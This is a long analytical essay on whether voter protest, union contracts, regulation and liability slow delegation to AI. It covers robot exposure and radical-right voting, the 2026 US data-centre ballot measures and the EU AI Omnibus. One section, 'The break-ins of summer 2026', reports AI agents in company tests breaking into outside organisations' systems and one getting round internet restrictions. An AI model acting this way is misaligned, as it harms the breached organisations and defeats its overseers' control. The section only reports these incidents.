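A person's current occupation can hide their exposure to robots. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans offices, for example, would look safe. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs a person like him would probably have held in the labour market before the robots came. They combined this with a score for how easily each job can be automated and with the pace of robot adoption in his country that year. An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also used robot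 adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home, to keep local politics from driving the result.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, support for these parties was 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, when average support was about 5%. That is a large difference relative to the average, but the great majority of exposed voters still chose other parties. The result held after the researchers allowed for opposition to immigration, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status, and globalisation.

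Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared robot adoption with other explanations, such as offshoring and trade, and found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in local labour markets with more robots. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot adoption had been lower. Those states decided a close election, so even a modest effect could have changed the result.

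Politicians may have responded as well. *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with about 0.8 more Trump visits in October 2016 and 0.45 more in November, though the October estimate is only weakly significant. The paper found no such pattern for Clinton. In manufacturing-heavy areas, House members also voted slightly further to the right where robot exposure was higher.

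None of this research shows that the votes slowed the adoption of robots. Petrova and colleagues put the number working worldwide at more than four million by September 2024. In the protest loop, delegation appears to lead to job loss, and job loss to protest, but the link from protest to restrictions is missing.

### When the anger lands elsewhere

The link may be missing partly because few of these voters were demanding restrictions on robots. Petrova and colleagues quote a passage from Trump's June 2016 speech at a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, in which he blames politicians and globalisation for sending jobs and factories to Mexico and overseas but doesn't mention machines. Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, reports Stanig's account of a similar shift in Europe, where people more exposed to automation tended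 to be more hostile to immigrants and more disenchanted with democracy.

Import competition did eliminate jobs, and people can oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to work, so these voters had not necessarily mistaken the cause of their troubles. But automation can influence votes even when it is not the issue people are voting on, and the policies that follow may do nothing to limit it or could even encourage it. If a government keeps out foreign workers and foreign goods, domestic firms have to produce more with scarcer labour, which gives them a reason to buy robots. The backlash would then lead to more automation, turning the protest loop into a reinforcing one.

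Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why the anger took a right-wing form, but he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test this when he spoke to Dolan. Exposure to robots also raised support for the radical left, but by less. The dockworkers' agreement makes Stanig's explanation plausible, since a union had identified the machine early, settled on a price and negotiated with the people who could pay it. Scattered voters have no comparable way to bargain over a robot, and Anelli and colleagues found in the 2019 version of their study that people exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics.

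Robots may be partly responsible for the unions' decline. *Unions and robots*, a study of US congressional districts from 2004 to 2014, found that members of Congress became less likely to vote with unions as robot adoption rose. It attributes this to falling union membership, which would make it an example of the leverage loop in a legislature. Fear of automation may have the opposite effect. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that those who thought a robot or AI might take their job were more inclined to join a union and favoured higher taxes and more generous government payments. Giving respondents information about the probability of losing their jobs changed how much tax and support they wanted. The survey measured intentions, and even if people acted on them, higher taxes and payments would compensate them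 for automation without necessarily slowing it.

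## Voters and unions against AI since 2023

Voters whose jobs were exposed to industrial robots seldom asked for restrictions on robots. But in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the largest test so far of political backlash against AI, voters did ask for restrictions on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Towns voted to limit them almost everywhere the question arose, and candidates who promised to pause construction won in states where developers had planned much of it. Protest can therefore lead to restrictions on data centres. It is less certain that these restrictions reduce delegation to AI, because a town can block a data centre and still use AI.

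### Forty of 41 measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres that day. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 results that favoured limits. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have permitted or endorsed them, though some news reports wrongly described all 40 as restrictions passed. The one result against limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

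International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* gives a lower figure, citing the news site Semafor for "more than 30" restrictions passed. That number probably comes from a partial count of the same results, since The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported the day after the vote that at least 33 places had voted to keep data centres out.

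The measures varied in force. Nine of the 40 results came from non-binding questions. Five of the approved measures banned all data centres, 12 banned some of them, and three, all in Maine, imposed a six-month pause. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an article by lawyers in National Law Review, found that the most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which still allows smaller facilities. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, unless the public votes to lift it.

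These towns were also joining an existing movement. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout (2026).

### Did data centres decide the election?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Voters were more worried about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in a separate exit poll that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. So the issue mattered to a majority, but the 56% doesn't show that it changed nearly that many votes.

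The clearest political change was in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, states that had been favourable to the industry, where Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line stances on data centres as part of their platforms. The winners, Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Amy Acton in Ohio and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, had all backed moratoriums.

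A University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 gives some reason to think the issue of data centres helped Democrats. Its researchers reported in Talking Points Memo that 48% of people who opposed data centres intended to vote for their local Democrat for the House, and 25% for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show which came first. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because they opposed data centres, while others may have already liked the Democrats and followed them in opposing data centres.

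Industry money did little to prevent any of this. Leading the Future, a political committee created in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates, lost the only competitive general-election race it entered, in South Carolina. This is weak evidence about what money can do, because the industry mostly stayed out of competitive general-election races. According to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS (2026), Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races.

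Leading the Future had one notable win in the primaries. It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the author of a New York AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan by about four points. But Public First had spent about $13.2 million supporting him, and the winner had the governor's endorsement and a well-funded committee of his own, so Leading the Future's spending may not have been why Bores lost.

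Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to shape politics, and an industry this rich should be a clear example. But the local campaigns won despite being outspent about 100 to 1 by tech companies and their allies, by one advocacy group's estimate in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group opposes data centres and may have exaggerated the ratio, but even a much smaller one would mean that votes counted for more than money in these contests.

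### Abbott's pause

Some politicians acted before anyone voted. In November 2025, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called his state the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026, he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid and told regulators not to let any project proceed until the audit was finished. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reports that connection requests totalled over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

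The order had large gaps. It exempted projects with their own power supply and those outside the main grid's territory, such as in El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). KERA News estimated that it could have delayed about 300 large data centres (*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026), but many others fell outside it. Abbott also promised to stop new state permits, but the state shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still being issued.

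Hinojosa called the audit a ploy to save the governor's election chances, and he lost to her anyway. Whatever his motives, he went from promoting data centres to holding them up in nine months, with a vote approaching. The protest loop can evidently work through a politician's expectation of losing office, so its effect need not be delayed until after the election. Such a pause may end soon after the vote, though, unless the winner has reasons to keep it.

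### What the voters objected to

In the Amherst survey, 65% of respondents opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, they most often cited environmental damage (28% of answers), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its makers (13%) and utility bills (10%). None of these categories is about people losing influence over the economy or the state. The closest is distrust of AI, and the respondent the researchers quote from that group wanted AI better regulated and proven safe before large-scale use.

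The survey may understate such worries, because a question about a nearby data centre prompts answers about water and noise. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both rising energy prices and people's fear of being replaced by AI. He has an interest in that interpretation, but the CBS result is consistent with it.

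If people mean what they told the Amherst researchers, this is the loop at work:

*data-centre construction → (+) local harm → (+) protest → (+) restrictions → (−) data-centre construction*

The loop is balancing but does not include delegation, which is linked to it in two ways. More delegation increases demand for data centres, and fewer data centres should make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would discourage delegation. Both links are weak, because a data centre in Ohio may do work for an insurer in London, and more efficient chips can support more delegation from the same building. If computing becomes scarce, suppliers will tend to sell it to the highest bidders, who may well be the employers with the most expensive staff to replace.

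The industry's reply to the backlash fits this loop well. Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, said before the election that voters want the jobs and revenue from data centres but "want the risks and downsides mitigated and addressed". According to Truthout, he blamed speculative developers who ignored local opposition and environmental standards for giving the whole industry a bad name, and said data centres are welcome in states that build them properly.

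Some evidence supports him. In earlier CBS polling, more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. In TechRadar's *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’*, Hinojosa herself says, "It is not that I hate data centers", and wants communities to help decide whether and how they are built. Matt Sforza, an Ohio teacher who planned to vote for his town's ban, told reporters that people probably do need data centres, but not beside schools and houses.

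Only 11% of people in the Amherst survey would support an AI data centre in their own community, which counts against Vlasto's view. Voters also rejected all seven non-binding measures that expressed support for development. That could reflect distrust of companies' promises as much as hostility to the technology, and companies are now trying to regain trust. Amazon has promised cleaner backup generators and more disclosure about water, while Google says it will stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. President Trump has proposed that companies pay a "dividend" to affected towns.

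If Vlasto is right, protest would fade as companies recycled their water, paid for their own power and compensated the neighbours, and construction would continue. That would be a success for the towns, much as the 1960 container agreement was for registered dockworkers, but it would not slow delegation. The backlash would be a lasting counter-force only if opposition to AI itself continued after the complaints about the buildings had faded.

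### How much construction is at risk

After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. The figure is plausible, since the investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that Texas, Georgia and Ohio alone account for more than 40% of planned capacity (Hindustan Times, *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*).

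Projects exposed to a moratorium may be delayed rather than cancelled. If every exposed project waited 18 months, the length New Mexico legislators are considering, and no developer moved elsewhere, the average delay across all planned US capacity would be about eight months (45% of 18). The real figure should be lower, because moratoriums will have exemptions and not every exposed state will adopt one. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, guessed on election night that 25% to 35% of the next year's building could be at risk.

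Projects that already have approval will mostly go ahead. State law often protects them from later restrictions, and Michael Webber, an energy specialist at the University of Texas, says in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that everything now being developed or built in the state will continue. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written by lawyers, expects existing sites to gain value and perhaps charge higher rents, since they will face less new competition. Current owners therefore have a reason to favor a moratorium.

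Developers can also build elsewhere. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) relays Politico's view that the results are unlikely to halt data centres but could make them more expensive, and that large companies might move to states with fewer restrictions. The Trump administration has promoted building on federal land, partly to get round state and local opposition. Escaping American moratoriums by going abroad may be somewhat harder, because days after the election Trump, the industry's most powerful supporter, threatened to penalise US companies that build overseas.

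The overall forecast is still for rapid growth. The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand* cites a later Goldman note saying that a further 52 gigawatts of US capacity could come online in 2028, although the bank warned that policy changes after the midterms might moderate growth. On present evidence, the backlash looks strong enough to raise costs and delay part of the next wave of data centres, but too weak to stop it. Physical shortages of power and chips may slow growth more, but they don't depend on voters.

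### What officials have done since

By early December 2026, the response was mostly pledges and draft bills. The new governors had not yet taken office, and the legislatures of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona would not meet until January.

In Texas, Hinojosa will be able to extend Abbott's pause largely on her own authority. She has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved, and her other promises need the state Senate, which Republicans still control. Many of those Republicans have changed sides too. On the first day for filing bills, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect signed on to a bill to end the sales tax exemption for data centres, as National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reports. The state originally expected the exemption to cost $14.6 million over two years, and now projects $3.3 billion for 2028–29.

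A second Senate bill, from 15 Republicans and one Democrat, covers water use, cooling and grid connections. It would let regulators halt construction when a developer breaks utility rules, according to Kirkpatrick in *Bi-Partisan Bill To Regulate Data Centers Introduced In Austin*. If the bill passes, its rules will take effect in September 2027, more than a year after Abbott's order. Both bills would make data centres pay more and meet stricter standards, without capping how many Texas allows.

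New Mexico may go further. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed a statewide moratorium in July, other legislators told them it had no chance of passing. By December, the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day, and some Democrats wanted an outright ban. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports Lara Cadena's worry that colleagues who once helped a huge data-centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI now support the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow it. One of them, Nathan Small, says he is responding to constituents' concerns about electricity and water. Legislators with either motive would vote for a pause, so the rules they support afterwards will be better evidence of their intentions.

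Announcing a restriction before it takes effect can backfire, as it did in Arizona. ABC15's *How data centers could test Arizona Democrats’ unity* reports that Democrats there secured a three-year freeze on sales tax incentives for data centres, but developers rushed to apply before it began, and the state approved 107 projects. Some of these may never go ahead. The incoming legislative leaders say they would consider a moratorium, but Governor Katie Hobbs, also a Democrat, said in September that a statewide one was not the answer. A long public debate over a moratorium could set off another rush, this time for permits.

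National restrictions look further off. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has backed a nationwide moratorium and Democrats will control both houses of Congress, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### Contracts that limit AI at work

Unions have bargained over delegation to AI more directly, because they negotiate with the employer who decides whether a machine does the job. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting contract lets studios use AI but removes much of the saving. Under its terms, AI is not a writer, and the text it generates is not literary or source material. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft therefore cannot pay the lower rate for a rewrite or use the draft to reduce the writer's credit.

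Studios must also tell writers when material the studio gives them comes from AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to if the company agrees. The contract set minimum staffing for many television series at three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes. It left open a large dispute over whether studios may train AI on union members' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

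Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises their pay by about 62% and keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Ports may still add partly automated cranes, but according to press accounts, employers must hire at least one worker for each crane they add. Trump publicly sided with the union against automation while president-elect.

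The hiring rule forms a balancing loop like the old New York container royalty. It may be just as weak, since one worker's wages may be small compared with what a crane saves. The ban, by contrast, has no effect until an employer wants to remove the last person, and then it blocks the change completely. The East Coast union has kept part of the right to refuse machines that the West Coast union sold in 1960, and has also won a large pay rise.

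Unlike most of the data-centre votes, both agreements respond to delegation itself, but they cover few people. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a company without such an agreement can replace its copywriters or call-centre staff without negotiating. The contracts also expire. The writers' contract ran until May 2026, and the dockworkers' ends in September 2030. At each renewal, the union has to win its terms again from employers who may by then have a better substitute for its members.

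## Regulation set off by visible harm

Unlike a union contract, a law can bind every employer in a country, and it usually lasts until legislators repeal it. But legislators often wait for a harm that the public can see:

*delegation → (+) visible harm → (+) public attention → (+) rules → (−) delegation*

Suppose hospitals let an AI system read scans, the system misses several cancers, and newspapers report the deaths. The legislature then requires a doctor to read every scan. This is a balancing loop, because the harm from delegating to AI leads hospitals to delegate less.

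Its last link depends on the kind of rule. If legislators instead ordered hospitals to buy a better-tested system, three links would replace it:

*rules → (+) safety → (+) trust → (+) delegation*

The whole loop would then be reinforcing, and the same deaths would end up increasing delegation.

### How attention becomes law

In political science, a focusing event is one that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change political agendas. By his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues discuss in *During Disaster* (2021), such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because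 nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many visible harms don't lead to regulation. School shootings get a great deal of attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. A single event is also less likely to produce a law than a series of similar ones.

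Public attention to a problem doesn't last long. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage issue-attention cycle. In the first stage, experts worry but the public doesn't notice, although conditions are usually worse then than when the public does notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third, they learn what a solution would require, including giving up some of their own benefits. Interest fades in the fourth, often because a newer issue has arrived. By the fifth, the public has mostly moved on, but the agencies and programmes it demanded usually survive with less money. These matter more for a feedback map than the alarm does, because a standing inspectorate can keep responding after news coverage stops.

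### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative sold in 46 countries by the late 1950s. Many doctors recommended it for morning sickness. On 15 November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected it of causing severe malformations in babies. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

The United States had largely escaped thalidomide's harm because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held up the drug's approval while she asked for more evidence. But Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company seeking approval had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver, whose drug bill was losing momentum in Congress, alerted the press, and The Washington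 Post put the story on its front page on 15 July. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, and they took effect the following February.

Kennedy signed the law nearly eleven months after Lenz's warning, but for the first eight of those months most Americans had not heard of thalidomide. By the time they did, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, the drug had been off the market in Germany and Britain for eight months. Once the story broke, Congress needed only 87 days, partly because Kefauver had spent more than two years on hearings and had a bill ready.

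The law also required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and the FDA to approve it before sale. Previously, a drug was approved automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Approvals of new drugs fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the decade after. This comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes in drug research, but the size of the fall suggests that rules adopted after a disaster can slow a technology considerably.

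Kefauver's hearings were originally about a slower harm, drug prices and marketing, as Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts. His bill contained price controls, but according to the FDA they were dropped. The requirement that drugs be effective did pass, although it had nothing to do with the birth defects, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. A disaster can therefore help pass a rule against a less visible harm, but legislators choose which rule.

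Thalidomide first went on sale in the United States in 1998, as a treatment for complications of leprosy. Strict rules made it acceptable to sell such a notorious drug. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests.

### Cruise loses its permits

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says it did so because the cars were unsafe for the public and the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps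 the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023), Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

The response was much faster than in 1962 because the department could already suspend permits without a new law. It also reduced delegation directly, since Cruise could now test its cars only with a safety driver on board. But it applied to only one company, which could return to driverless operation by meeting the department's safety conditions.

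Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Its rival Waymo kept its permits, opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and by spring 2025 was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. The suspension may have helped Waymo by showing passengers that regulators would take unsafe cars off the road, but Waymo could have grown just as fast without it. Either way, the feedback loop addressed only safety, and a safe robotaxi takes over a driver's work as completely as a dangerous one.

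### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies reacted before any law required them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

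OpenAI nevertheless began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. After an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, it paused much more of its work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. These pauses came within days or weeks, faster than the response in any of the other cases. They responded to the companies' loss of control over their agents, and customers could still delegate to the models already on sale. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. If those safeguards work, its customers will have less reason to keep people overseeing the agents.

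The government's response was weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI companies. The break-ins may not have prompted the investigation, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

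Congress passed the drug amendments about twelve weeks after the Post's story, but eleven weeks after the attack the federal government had obtained only a promise. One likely reason for the difference is that the victims in 2026 were organisations rather than children. Another is that Trump had publicly rejected AI guardrails that September, while Kennedy was willing to sign a bill.

### One law that tightened and loosened

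The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess credit or decide who receives public benefits. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a simplification package. A few weeks later, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people on request, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, attributes the ban to the resulting outrage.

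Legislators put the ban into the same law that weakened other parts of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Since 2 December it has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains.

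Smaller changes went in the same direction. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood the AI they worked with, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* maintains that nothing already in force was rolled back, but this change seems to contradict that, since the original duty had applied since February 2025. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, a label that can put a system in the high-risk category. The definition no longer includes systems that only serve functions such as automation, convenience or efficiency.

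In one law, the EU tightened its rules on a harm that anyone could see in a photograph and loosened them on harms that build up over many decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. The official reason for the delay, however, is that technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the duties more burdensome than expected. Unlike those duties, a ban on one kind of image doesn't need years of work on standards.

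That explanation is probably true, but the pattern remains. Vivid harms tend to be easy to define, and few respectable businesses will defend making fake nudes. Duties on hiring or credit software are harder to specify and cost many ordinary companies money. This is Downs's third stage, in which people discover that the solution takes away something they value. The Omnibus is only one law, though, and the postponed duties still exist.

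Even the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, a response to visible harm, has been hard to enforce. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Yet on the first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators who were due 15 months earlier. The ban also does not restrict the delegation of work to AI. A company may still sell a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards against producing such nudes, so an advertising agency can still replace its photographers with one.

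### Why losing influence rarely makes news

Gradual disempowerment meets almost none of Birkland's criteria. A city council's decision to let an AI system rank housing applications is not a sudden event, and it is no longer rare once a hundred councils have done the same. Each step may look like an improvement, with shorter queues and lower costs. The loss is spread across everyone who might once have persuaded an official to reconsider, and the public and policymakers do not all learn of it at once.

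Downs's conditions are just as discouraging. He expects attention to fade when only a minority suffers badly, when the arrangement responsible benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem is no longer exciting. Early delegation to AI fits all three. For example, when billing software replaces a few thousand clerks, they lose their jobs, millions of customers pay slightly less, and the subject is too dull to hold television viewers' attention. Later, most people might be worse off, which would remove the first condition, but they might also have less power to respond.

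Statistics that track a slow problem, called indicators, can bring it to legislators' attention. DeLeo and colleagues argue that indicators can work like a focusing event when they rise quickly. In their analysis of disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020, only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on attention in both Congress and the New York Times. They also observe that people responded more to round numbers, such as 100,000 deaths, than to the daily count. A jump in unemployment that people blamed on AI could have a similar effect.

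People's loss of control over decisions to AI would not show up in the usual statistics. A ministry where officials approve whatever an AI system recommends would employ as many officials as before, sign the same number of letters and report the same budget. Someone would have to start measuring how often officials overrule the system before a fall in that number could alarm anyone.

### When safety rules speed delegation

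European legislators openly want wider use of AI. The Omnibus restates that the AI Act aims "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. That goal is reasonable if the worry is dangerous or discriminatory systems, but it fits poorly with the worry about disempowerment, because an AI system that makes fair, accurate loan decisions gives a bank no reason to bring back its loan officers.

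Whether a safety rule speeds or slows delegation depends on why buyers hesitate. A hospital that fears misdiagnoses will buy more once an independent body has certified the system. A small accountancy firm that already trusts the software but can barely afford it will buy less if compliance raises the price. The fall in drug approvals after 1962 suggests that the cost of compliance can outweigh the gain in trust for years, at least for new products. Over a longer period, trust may matter more, because developers learn to comply cheaply while buyers' confidence keeps growing.

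### Can general laws reach slow harms?

Legislators sometimes act before a disaster. The EU adopted the AI Act without one, and DeLeo and colleagues note that avian influenza led American policymakers to revise the liability laws for vaccines even though it never became a pandemic. One could argue that general laws can cope with gradual disempowerment because a broad statute, once in place, covers harms that nobody would have campaigned about.

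A New York law on chatbots provides some support. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) reports that supporters had cited vivid cases in which chatbots allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide. But the law covers much more than suicide. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists flattery, claiming a relationship with the user and posing as an authority figure among the forbidden features. AI can slowly gain influence over people through such features, and limiting them could weaken the attachment that Jedlička expects to work in AI's favour.

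However, the law protects only people under 18. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) notes that it also exempts internal business and employee productivity tools, and much delegation to AI happens through these tools. Georgia, Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws.

Illinois shows that legislators can also act on harm they only foresee. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). It addresses large-scale harms such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyber-attacks, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims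 to mitigate risks* (2026). People could picture such attacks without having suffered one. Auditing a company's precautions against them gives an auditor no reason to check how many Illinois offices have replaced their clerks with AI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in late 2025 and applying from 1 January 2027, has the same emphasis. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident to report. The Act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If Downs is right that such bodies outlast the alarm that led to them, legislators could later ask the office to track delegation as well. California may also extend its rules. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader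 With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

The EU's human oversight duties come closest to protecting human influence itself. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their output, overrule it and stop the system. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A bank that obeyed both would have to keep some staff who understood lending, which would counter the disinvestment in human skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

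But neither article limits how much an organisation delegates. One trained overseer could be responsible for a thousand decisions a day or a million, so the duty slows delegation without forming a balancing loop, and its effect weakens as the volume grows. The list of high-risk uses also leaves large gaps. Its employment category covers AI that hires, monitors or dismisses workers, but not AI that does their work.

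The Omnibus postponed these duties, among others, by 16 months. If delegation doubled every year, it would reach about two and a half times its starting level during the delay, and the overseers would begin work in organisations already used to operating without them.

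## Liability and insurance costs

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, can slow delegation to AI without a new regulator, because injured people can sue. A company that expects to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to leave the work with a person, and it can estimate those payments in advance.

### The break-even loss

Suppose a firm can give a task to a person or to an AI system, and an error by either would cost the firm an amount L in damages. The expected cost of each option is the price of the work plus the chance of an error times L. The person is the cheaper choice when

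*cost of person + (human error rate × L) < cost of AI + (AI error rate × L)*

As long as the AI makes more errors, solving for L gives the break-even loss:

*L\* = (cost of person − cost of AI) / (AI error rate − human error rate)*

If a person costs $20 per task and gets 1% of tasks wrong, while the AI costs $1 and gets 3% wrong, L\* is $19 divided by 0.02, or $950. The firm keeps people only where an error costs more than $950. It would automate questions about late parcels, where a wrong answer might cost $30, and keep people checking prescriptions.

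If AI errors fall to 2%, L\* doubles from $950 to $1,900, and at 1.1% it reaches $19,000. Lowering the AI's price has much less effect, since even free AI would raise L\* only to $1,000. Liability therefore protects human work mainly while AI is clearly less accurate than people.

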